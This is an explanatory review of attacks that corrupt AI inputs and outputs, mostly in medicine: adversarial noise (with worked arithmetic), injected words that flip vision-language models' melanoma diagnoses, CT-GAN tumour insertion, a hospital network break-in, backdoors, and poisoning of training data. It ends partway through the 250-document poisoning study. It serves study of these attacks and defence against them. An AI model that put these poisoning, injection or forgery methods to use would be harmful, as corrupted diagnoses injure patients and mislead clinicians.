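# Attacks that manipulate what AI systems take in or put out, and the harm they can do to people

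## How tampering with an AI system can lead to injury

An integrity attack on an AI system deliberately makes the system's data or results wrong, as opposed to stealing them or making them unavailable. Such an attack can injure someone when a doctor, driver or machine acts on the result. For example, AI models read scans, find the lane for a car and help set insulin doses. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace much of the field to spam. In 2004 researchers showed that small edits could get a message past simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, with small changes to their inputs.

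Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested an attack on three vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in the versions available to any customer in April 2026. Each was given 52 magnified skin photographs, showing 26 harmless moles and 26 invasive melanomas that had already been diagnosed by laboratory examination of the tissue. On the unaltered photographs, the models were right 58% to 62% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then added one word naming the wrong diagnosis to each photograph, either in the picture itself or in its metadata, the descriptive data stored inside an image file. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 1.9%.

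The rest of the answers showed little sign of the change, and anyone checking for a malfunction would have seen a system that looked more reliable than before. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, except for GPT-5.4's, which rose. When the researchers repeated each question three times, the models returned the same label in 98% to 100% of cases, more often than on clean images. Their guesses at the patient's age, sex and body site barely changed.

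Güler and colleagues call their design a worst case because the attacker knew the true diagnosis of every spot and wrote the opposite. The photographs came from a public archive, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. Whether the same attack could hurt a patient depends on who could add the word and what would be done with the answer.

### Where an attacker can get in

Suppose a clinic uses an AI model to sort skin photographs. The model's weights, which are numbers learned from training data, determine how it responds. Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in the data a model learns from or looks things up in. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues date the first backdoor of this kind to 2017, when researchers trained an image classifier to give a label they had chosen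 to any picture containing a small patch. Good results on ordinary accuracy tests are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because the test pictures will normally lack the trigger.

Once the model is in use, an attacker can also tamper with its live input. The attacker can submit an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately changed, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. If the input comes from a sensor instead of a file, the attacker can try sensor spoofing, which means feeding the sensor a false physical or electronic signal.

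Language models can also be attacked through prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as an instruction although it comes from someone with no authority to give one. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the model processes, such as a web page, an email or a patient's file. Prompt injection is possible because the developer's instructions and the outside data reach the model through the same channel, a weakness that Vassilev and colleagues compare to a decades-old flaw in databases. Many systems fetch documents when a user asks a question and add them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), so anyone who can edit one of those documents can insert instructions for the model. The false word on the mole photographs is a borderline case. Güler and colleagues class it as prompt injection, but a diagnosis on its own seems closer to planted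 evidence than to an instruction.

Attackers can also change a model's weights or working memory after someone has built and checked the model, which is called model tampering. Or they can alter the model's output on its way to a screen or a patient record, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

The result of a tampered system reaches either a person or a device. A person may reject it, although automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgement or other evidence, makes that less likely. A closed-loop system measures, decides and acts without a person approving each step. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines its subject by the same loop, as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. In such a system, a false reading leads to a movement or a dose, whose effect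 feeds into the next reading.

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has corrected the March 2025 edition but not replaced it. The taxonomy covers most of these attacks, though it sometimes names and divides them differently.

| Point in the system | Attack | Class in the NIST taxonomy | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
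| Training data | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Data, targeted or backdoor poisoning | Part of the training set |
| Live input | Adversarial example | Evasion | The input before the model receives it |
| Live input | Sensor spoofing | No entry of its own | The sensor or its surroundings |
| Live input | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting attack | The ordinary user interface |
| Retrieved material | Indirect prompt injection, data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection | A document the system will read |
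| Weights or working memory | Model tampering | Model poisoning, in part | The model file, its supplier or the machine it runs on |
| Output | Altered result | Left to ordinary cybersecurity | The network, record or display |

The third column has gaps because the taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to older classifications. An altered result can harm a patient whichever kind of attack caused it, so an account of injuries has to include both.

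### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. The NIST taxonomy lists four attacker goals: to make a system unavailable, to violate its integrity, to extract private information and, for systems that generate text or images, to get around the owner's restrictions on use. Attacks that cause injury mostly fall under the second goal, but the attacker need not intend the injury. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), recounting Finlayson and colleagues' 2019 survey of attacks on medical AI, describes a financial motive, in which a manipulated scan or record could help a fraudulent insurance claim pass an automated check. The false entry can stay in the patient's file, where the next doctor reads it.

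Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's training data, architecture and settings, and usually has its weights. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works inside, and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to defeat an image classifier. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as cases where the attacker knows the architecture but doesn't have the weights.

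Keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection, because an attack computed on one model can also work on others. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a single faint noise pattern against one pathology model, a large general-purpose network that turns images of stained tissue into features for later diagnosis. They added the same pattern to images for six other such models, whose weights they did not use, and all six lost accuracy. The pattern also worked on two networks of an older, very different design, and the accuracy of one fell from 92.75% to 46.89% on one set of tissue images. Because the pattern disrupts the features without pushing them toward a chosen result, the wrong answers are spread over many classes. Someone who wanted a particular false diagnosis would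 need a more targeted attack.

When a model runs on a phone or wearable device, an attacker can buy the device and take it apart. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on the security of such models. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did, and half of the defences protected the maker's intellectual property. General defences from outside this literature can offer some protection, but research on these models has focused more on preventing theft of the model than on protecting users from wrong answers.

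### The arithmetic of an adversarial example

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let x be an image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and training consists of adjusting θ to make L small. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change d to the image that makes L as large as possible:

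$$\max_{d} \; L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y) \quad \text{subject to } |d_i| \le e \text{ for every pixel } i$$

The limit e is the most that any single pixel may change, and it is a proxy for the requirement that a person not notice the changes.

A linear model shows why a small e can be enough. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products to get a score s, which the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−s)) turns into a probability. If pixel i has weight w_i and changes by d_i, the score changes by w_i × d_i. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker moves every pixel by the full e allowed, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the total shift as e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

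Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the model's weights have an average size of 0.01. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to e = 0.02, about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image, the score can shift by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.0. An image that originally scored −1, a 27% probability of disease, could then score +1, a 73% probability. With a cut-off at 50%, the diagnosis would change from no disease to disease.

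Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel moves by 0.02 in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02. That changes the probability by less than half a percentage point. Showing that a product tolerates noisy images is therefore very weak evidence that it will withstand an attack. The attacker's advantage also grows with the size of the image. At the same average weight, an attacker can cause four times the shift in an image with four times as many pixels, without changing any pixel more than before.

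Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger e, 0.25, but the digits were nearly pure black and white and people could still read them. They took the result to mean that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks also behave almost linearly. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network was markedly less linear along the path from an image to its adversarial version than in a random direction. The linear case is still a sound guide to how tiny changes add up. For deep networks, attackers get better results by taking many small steps, recomputing the best direction after each one and staying within e throughout.

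Medical models fail at similar or smaller values of e. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), changes to chest X-rays with e = 0.021 were invisible to the eye but made a classifier give the wrong diagnosis. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites experiments in which changes with e = 0.004, about one grey level, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

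A defence called adversarial training follows from the same formula. The developer trains the model on the worst images the attacker can find, and keeps finding new ones as training goes on. This makes the model more resistant to such images but doesn't solve the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced one network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while two comparison networks trained with random noise still had error rates of 86% and 90%. Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy on digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on small colour photographs. The defended model usually also loses some accuracy on clean images, which is a real drawback in a clinic where nobody may ever attack it.

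Attacks that limit the change to each pixel may have little to do with real tampering. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) objects that mathematically constrained noise may not resemble the alterations that would plausibly enter a hospital's imaging system. Stickers on a road sign are plainly visible, and when they work, it is because people see them and think nothing of it.

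### From access to injury

For an attack to end in an injury, five things have to happen. The attacker gains access to some point on the path. The system produces a wrong result. Nobody, and no automatic check, detects it. A person or a device acts on it. The action, or the failure to act, harms someone's body. The probability of injury is the product of the five, each taken on condition that the ones before it have happened:

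$$P(\text{injury}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{undetected}) \times P(\text{action}) \times P(\text{harm})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker already has access to an AI system and the attack produces a wrong result 95% of the time. If half of those results go unnoticed, half of the unnoticed ones lead to action, and a fifth of those actions do harm, then about 5% of attempts injure someone. An attack that usually produces a wrong result can therefore carry a much lower risk of injury, though a 5% risk across thousands of patients would still mean many injuries.

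Most experiments measure only the second step, as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the system did what the attacker wanted. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts the percentage of inputs that a model classifies wrongly after the change, and notes that this figure does not show how visible the change was. The percentage also depends on how accurate the model was before the attack. On the mole photographs, the models were wrong about 40% of the time with no attack, so an attack that had no effect would still score about 40%.

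An attack's success rate also does not measure how serious the wrong answer was. If a model calls a harmless mole malignant, the patient may have a small, unnecessary operation, but if it calls a melanoma benign, the cancer can spread while treatment is delayed. *MPIB* (2026), a set of test cases for prompt injection in medicine, therefore checks whether the model obeyed the injected instructions and also grades the type and severity of harm in its answers. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports that, in results on those cases, obedience and clinical harm can diverge substantially.

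Automatic detection of adversarial examples is unreliable. Vassilev and colleagues report that one research team got past ten published detection methods, and that detecting these examples has proved as difficult as building a model that resists them. People can check a model's result against other evidence, such as the patient's condition, an earlier scan or a second opinion, but a wrong result may already have influenced them. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* points out that an X-ray system that sorts images by urgency can push a sick patient's film down the queue or draw the radiologist's eye to the wrong place, even though the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. In a closed-loop system, there may be no person checking the output, and detection then depends on safeguards that engineers have built in, such as a maximum dose or an independent sensor.

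### Errors, self-deception and ransomware

Some failures look like integrity attacks but have other causes, most commonly ordinary model error. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas on the untouched photographs, so the false word could make it miss only four more. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised 16, but called all of them benign with the false word. For a person with a melanoma, Gemini was therefore dangerous with or without an attack, while most of the danger from Claude came from the attack. The NIST taxonomy excludes inaccuracy that occurs without an adversary, but a study of attacks has to measure it to work out how much harm the attack adds.

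A user may also trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice and then follow it. NIST classifies such tricks as direct prompting attacks, whose goal is often misuse. The user may be harmed, but no third party has corrupted information that someone else relies on. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the ordinary user is often the victim. The distinction can be unclear when one person types and another reads, as when a clinic's chatbot summarizes a patient's message for a nurse.

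Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, is an attack on availability. It can delay treatment with fatal results, but staff know that they have lost access to information. In an integrity attack, the system keeps running with altered information, so staff may not notice that anything is wrong. Theft of information is a separate kind of attack, but an attacker who extracts the details of a model can then mount stronger white-box attacks against it.

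### Laboratory tests, product tests and real attacks

Evidence about integrity attacks comes in three grades. In a laboratory test, researchers attack a model on their own computers, usually with public data. Wang and colleagues tested their noise pattern this way, attaching their own simple classifiers to published pathology models and attacking stored images. Such a test can show that a weakness exists and how large it is under stated conditions, but not whether an outsider could have put the altered image into a hospital's system.

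A test on a deployed product uses the version that customers use, including any filters and checks the company has put around the model. The experiment on mole photographs was this kind of test because it used the public chat interfaces. It gives stronger evidence about the second step in the chain, but none about the later steps. The products were general chatbots, not certified medical devices, so the result does not apply directly to software that a regulator has cleared for reading skin lesions.

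The third grade is a malicious attack on a system in real use. Headline writers often confuse it with the second. Vassilev and colleagues list several commercial security products that researchers managed to evade, including a malware detector and an email filter, and note that these demonstrations did not lead to real attacks. The real attacks on AI that they describe tend to be cruder than the research literature suggests. In one study, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing an optimal change.

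## Medical scans altered before anyone reads them

A CT scanner uses X-rays to build a three-dimensional picture of the body, stored as a stack of images called slices. The stack travels over the hospital's network from the scanner to a storage server, then to a radiologist's screen. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone with access to that path could add or remove signs of lung cancer well enough to deceive radiologists. Researchers still use the paper's altered scans to test tools that detect tampering.

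### Adding and removing a tumour

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes fake images, and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. After training, the attacker keeps only the generator. Mirsky and colleagues trained two GANs on scans from a free public archive. One used 169 large lung nodules, rounded growths that can be a sign of cancer, and the other used 867 tiny harmless ones.

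Both generators fill in only a small part of a scan. In training, each received small cubes of lung with the centre blanked out and had to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The generator trained only on large nodules fills every gap with a large nodule, while the one trained only on tiny specks fills it with something close to healthy lung, erasing whatever was there before.

The program then has to put the new cube back into the scan without leaving a visible join. Resizing the cube blurs it, so the program adds random grain to match the rest of the scan. It then blends the new tissue with the original, giving the new tissue less and less weight toward the edges. The process runs without human help, which matters because the radiologist may read the scan within minutes and many hospital image systems have no direct internet connection.

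Simpler forgeries are easier to spot. When the researchers used a program to paste real nodules from other patients into ten scans, one of their radiologists identified all ten as fakes. The pasted nodules cut across airways, and their grain did not match that of the surrounding lung. The same radiologist also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

### What the radiologists saw

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans, 70 tampered with and 30 authentic. They spent about ten minutes on each scan. For the first 80, they did not know the purpose of the experiment. The researchers also ran those 80 through an AI model that had won a million-dollar lung cancer detection contest in 2017.

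| Scans in the first round | Number of scans | Wrong diagnoses by the radiologists | Wrong diagnoses by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules added | 30 | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Nodules removed | 30 | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| Untouched, no cancer | 10 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Untouched, cancer | 10 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

On the untouched scans, the radiologists and the AI made one mistake in 80 readings, so the tampering accounts for nearly all the errors. These counts come from the paper's breakdown by patient, and its summary figures are slightly higher. In the introduction, the radiologists' error rate on removed cancers is 94%, compared with 90% in the breakdown. The introduction also has the AI misdiagnosing every patient whose scan was tampered with, although it found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose nodules had been removed. When the researchers asked whether anything had seemed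 abnormal, one radiologist mentioned some noise near one of the removals, and the others mentioned nothing.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them tampered with. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules and 87% of those with removed ones. The paper also gives averages of 70% and 90%, which count the AI as a fourth reader that was fooled every time. The warning helped with added nodules but did very little for removals. One radiologist found a recurring pattern that revealed several of the added nodules. Counted site by site, the radiologists recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly flagged 5 of 23 unaltered sites.

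The second round had only five scans of each kind, so each of its percentages is based on 15 readings. The first round is stronger evidence, since the three radiologists agreed closely. But all the scans came from an archive, so they could not examine the patients or order more tests.

### Getting into the hospital network

To find out whether an attacker could reach a scan, Mirsky and colleagues carried out a penetration test, a break-in at a hospital that had agreed to it. They entered the radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between the CT scanner and the network. They then scanned a medical dummy and checked that they could intercept the images.

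The test worked because the hospital did not encrypt its image traffic. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the usual protocols also reveal any change made on the way. Without it, a device on the cable can read a scan and pass on a different one without the scanner or the server detecting the change. The dummy's scan crossed the network twice, once unencrypted and once over a protocol that normally encrypts, but both copies were readable. Within ten minutes the researchers had also collected the passwords of more than 27 members of staff.

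The hospital was probably not unusual. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some older scanners and databases do not support encryption, and some hospitals assume that a network with no direct internet connection doesn't need it. But the researchers' internet search found 1,849 image servers that did have a direct connection.

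The study tested two steps toward an injury separately. The break-in gained access at one hospital, and the reading experiment produced wrong results that experts failed to detect. Nobody sent a tampered scan of a real patient to a doctor who was about to treat that patient.

### Changes that only the AI can see

CT-GAN changes what a scan shows. An attacker can instead create an adversarial example by adding noise too faint for people to notice. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested such noise on three models they had built to resemble leading medical systems. The models detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs, with 88% to 95% accuracy. The noise reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%. When the researchers computed the noise using a separately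 trained copy of each model rather than the model itself, accuracy was close to zero for the eye photographs, 15% for the X-rays and 38% for the skin photographs.

A radiologist who looks at such an X-ray sees a healthy lung and has good reason to distrust an AI that reports disease. *Jekyll* (2021), a study of forged medical images, argues that the attack is therefore ineffective as long as professionals still examine the images, and proposes visible forgeries instead. This argument is sound for clear cases but weaker for borderline ones. Specialists often disagree about those, so a wrong answer from the AI may look like a reasonable opinion, and automation bias makes a doctor more likely to accept it. The argument also doesn't apply when no professional examines the image. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first AI system that diagnoses an eye disease without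 a clinician.

Finlayson and colleagues also tried a visible patch, which they computed once and could then place on any image. It pushed accuracy below 10% even when they designed it without using the target model. A patch cut from a real image of the disease left accuracy at 67% or higher, so the effect came mostly from the computed pattern rather than from covering part of the image.

### Who would do this

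Noise too faint for people to see can fool an automated check without a human noticing, and in medicine such checks often decide who gets paid. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for a mole's removal only if a melanoma classifier confirms the need. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer started checking that the pictures came from the right patient, the dermatologist could add noise to a genuine photograph, which would still pass the identity check. In the paper's demonstration, added noise took a model from more than 99% confidence that a mole was benign to 100% confidence that it was malignant.

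The article describes other possible motives, some sympathetic. A company could alter the images taken after treatment in a drug trial to make its product look effective. A doctor who is sure that a patient needs a strong painkiller could word the record so that an insurer's algorithm approves the prescription. Patients could have surgery on a harmless mole or get a prescription for a drug that doesn't work.

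By 2019, Finlayson and colleagues had found no sophisticated attack of this kind in health care, though they saw the common practice of choosing billing codes to get past insurers' software as a crude forerunner. Finlayson (2019) added in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that attacks on imaging systems were still hypothetical, because no insurer seemed to be using AI to approve claims from images. He also thought people were unlikely to use these methods to hurt patients, since pacemaker hacks had existed for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to carry them out.

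Mirsky and colleagues take deliberate harm more seriously. They suggest that an attacker could add a fake cancer to a political candidate's scan, and the candidate might then withdraw. An attacker could also hide a real cancer to kill the patient, or alter a few scans and demand money to identify them. This last attack could affect many patients at once, because the hospital couldn't trust any recent scan until it found the altered ones.

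### From mammograms to synthetic X-rays

CT-GAN did not show whether the same approach would work on other images and with other readers. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into mammograms or remove it, working from 4,346 images of 1,284 women. They tested the altered images on a diagnostic AI they had trained themselves. The alterations changed the AI's answer on 69.1% of the images it had originally read correctly (42 of the 44 where cancer was removed and 209 of the 319 where it was inserted). The AI was weak even on unaltered images, missing 30 of the 74 that showed cancer.

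Zhou and colleagues asked five breast radiologists to tell real mammograms from altered ones. The radiologists caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and the more experienced readers were not consistently better. The researchers then trained them on 100 pairs of real and altered images. Two radiologists improved by about 15 percentage points, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced got worse, falling from 44% to 27%. One of the two who improved also became more suspicious of genuine images and recognised only 49% of them as real, down from 65%. The researchers didn't ask for a diagnosis, so their results measure how well radiologists spot forgeries, not how many cancers they would have missed.

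Forging images in this way took expertise and a lot of medical data. It has since become much easier because general image editors let users describe the change in words. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten such editors, including products from Google and OpenAI, to make 60,000 altered chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, adding a disease to half and removing one from the rest. They used an AI model to judge whether the results were convincing when developing the editing instructions, so the size of the collection does not show how many of the images would deceive a doctor.

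Two reader studies from 2026 give a better idea. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes the first, led by Mickael Tordjman and published in the society's journal *Radiology* in March. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half real and half generated by AI. When the researchers asked only whether they had noticed anything unusual about a set containing images made with ChatGPT, 41% recognised that some were artificial. Once they knew that some images were fake, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%, and those with more years of experience did no better.

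Tordjman described the fakes as too perfect, with very smooth bones and unusually symmetrical lungs. Even so, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. But the fake X-rays were generated from scratch rather than altered from a patient's scan, so an attacker who put one into someone's record would risk a mismatch with that person's earlier X-rays.

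The second study comes closer to tampering. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, made fake X-rays with newer image models from OpenAI and Google. Some fakes came from a written description alone. For others, the model also received a real, normal chest X-ray and added the disease to it. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, caught 56% of those made from a description alone and 34% of those made from a real X-ray. A real X-ray supplies believable anatomy and grain, so the model has less to generate. The researchers did not check whether the added disease was medically correct.

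The radiologists in that study also judged 7.6% of the genuine X-rays to be fake. That error rate would cause more false alarms in a hospital, where almost no images are fake, than in the study, where four out of five were. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 is fake and radiologists catch 45% of the fakes, as they did overall. They would raise about 170 false alarms for every fake they caught, and would probably stop raising alarms. When the radiologists in the chest X-ray study saw a missed fake next to a real X-ray of the same disease, they picked out the fake about 80% of the time, but a hospital rarely has a matching image to compare.

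### What happens to the patient

Suppose an attacker removes a nodule from a smoker's screening scan. The radiologist reports clear lungs, and the next screening may be a year away. The tumour keeps growing, and nobody has a reason to look again sooner unless symptoms appear. If the next scan is untouched, it will show a large nodule, which the doctors may well take for a new, fast-growing cancer without ever suspecting the earlier scan. By then the tumour may have spread, when a surgeon could have removed it a year earlier.

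The radiologists in the CT-GAN study thought a third of the cancers added to the scans called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample, and that all of them needed follow-up. A needle biopsy can make a lung collapse, and an operation can remove healthy tissue. Even if doctors only order repeat scans, the patient spends months believing they may have cancer.

However, a biopsy can expose a fake nodule. Doctors usually guide the needle with a fresh scan, which will show no nodule unless the attacker has altered that one too, and a pathologist will find no cancer in the sample. An attacker with lasting access could keep the deception going for longer, although a tissue sample would still contradict it. Mirsky and colleagues found that their generator could make a nodule appear to grow between scans, which doctors treat as a strong sign of cancer.

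Removing a cancer from a scan is more dangerous to the patient than adding one, because a clear result ends the investigation that might have exposed the tampering. In the CT-GAN study, radiologists also found removals harder to detect, even when they knew about the attack.

### Encryption, signatures and detectors

Encrypting traffic between the scanner, the server and the radiologist's computer would have stopped the hidden device in the hospital test from reading or changing scans. But this encryption protects scans only while they are being sent. An attacker who has broken into the storage server or the program that displays the images has access to the unencrypted files.

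A digital signature protects the file from undetected changes. When the scanner takes an image, it computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, that changes if even one pixel changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. The radiologist's software recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered scan. Finlayson and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which the hospital securely stores the hash when the scan is taken so that investigators can later compare it with the hash of the file. Both methods detect a forged tumour and invisible noise equally well, because they do not depend on what the change looks like.

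Signatures protect an image only between signing and checking. If an attacker controls the scanner's computer, that computer may sign an image that is already false. Malware in the viewing program can alter the image after the signature is checked. A computed patch stuck to a camera lens changes the scene before there is a file to sign, as Finlayson and colleagues noted in their 2018 experiments. Signatures would also do little at first against a patient who sends an insurer a synthetic X-ray, because a missing signature is suspicious only if most genuine images have one.

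Detectors look for traces of forgery in the image and need nothing from the scanner. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a detector that outperformed human experts on several types of scan. But a detector learns the traces left by particular image generators, and an attacker can use a different generator. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general weakness of existing detectors. They trained theirs on CT scans altered by one generator and tested it on scans altered by others, where it beat earlier detectors by about nine points on a standard 100-point measure of how well a detector separates real scans from fake ones. They also note that one earlier method works well on added tumours but has difficulty detecting removed ones, because the filled-in tissue is statistically close to healthy lung. *CTForensics* (2026) leaves checking whether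 a whole stack of slices is consistent to future work. Detectors would also face the same false-alarm problem as radiologists.

In 2019, few hospitals seem to have used any of these defences. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supported signatures, and some suppliers offered them, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital image system that used them. They also found no medical product that used watermarks, hidden signals that tampering would damage, and suggested that makers might worry about adding noise to a diagnostic image. Seven years later, RSNA and the chest X-ray study still recommended that hospitals adopt signatures and watermarks, and Pontorno and colleagues described hospital image systems as typically running on outdated protocols without strong security. None of them surveyed hospitals, so it is unclear how many now encrypt or sign their scans,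 but signing does not appear to be routine.

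## False medical information planted in training data and web sources

False medical text in a language model's training data could mislead anyone who asks the model about that topic, whereas a forged scan misleads the people treating one patient. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from public websites. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of contributing to that collection, so an attacker doesn't need access to a hospital.

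### The NYU experiment

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University (NYU) simulated a data-poisoning attack in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in early 2025. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study, concludes that even a small amount of planted misinformation can produce a model that endangers patients.

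The researchers replaced a small part of the Pile, a popular public collection of training text, with AI-generated false articles on chosen medical topics. NYU Langone, the university's health system, gives the example of an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. In a real attack, the false articles would have to be online when a developer's software collects pages. The researchers showed that an attacker could hide them in a page's code, where the software would copy them but human visitors would not see them.

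The smallest amount of planted misinformation that NYU Langone reports was 0.001% of the training data. In a training set of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 1 million tokens, or 1,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. Anyone with a text generator can produce that much cheaply.

The researchers judged harm by what the models wrote. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the 0.001% dose increased harmful completions by 4.8% when the researchers used adversarial prompts. The size of that effect depends on the starting rate and on whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If 10 answers in 100 were harmful before, a relative rise of 4.8% would make it 10.5, while a rise of 4.8 percentage points would make it almost 15. Either increase would be modest for one user but would add many harmful answers across a chatbot's millions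 of users.

A chatbot's false medical claim can injure a patient only if someone acts on it, so the most alarming claims are not necessarily the most dangerous. No surgeon would open a skull without anaesthesia because a chatbot called it safe. A doctor or patient is more likely to believe a less shocking falsehood, such as a claim that two drugs are safe to take together.

### Why medical benchmarks missed it

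Developers usually check a medical model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The poisoned models scored as well on these as models trained on clean data. One likely reason is that benchmark questions cover all of medicine, while the false articles covered only a few topics. If 5 of 1,000 questions concern a poisoned topic and the model gets all five wrong, its score falls by only half a percentage point. Many benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, and answering these is a different task from writing advice.

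In a later experiment, training a model on false statements instead of true ones barely changed its score on a general benchmark. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained copies of a model on false statements about capital cities or the spleen, and matching copies on the true versions. On the benchmark's 14,042 questions, the copy trained on false capitals scored 0.31 percentage points below the copy trained on true ones, and the copy trained on the false claim about the spleen scored 0.21 points below its counterpart. The two copies trained on false statements scored 4.4 and 8.0 points below the original model, but training on true statements caused almost the same loss, so the drop would have given a developer no reason to suspect false data.

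Asking about the poisoned fact directly would work better, but the developer would need to know which fact to ask about. Even then, a model's answer poorly predicts what happens when someone relies on it. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a program picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. After heavy training on false capitals, eight models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct questions, but false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

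Models also switched from true to false picks when the underlying fact seemed intact. With a smaller dose, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 picks that changed from true to false in one model, and 12 of 18 in the other. If medical facts behave similarly, a chatbot could answer a question about a drug correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment. Capitals are much simpler than treatment decisions, however, so the effect may differ in size.

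### Gibberish from 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker might need even less text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, also called parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by random gibberish.

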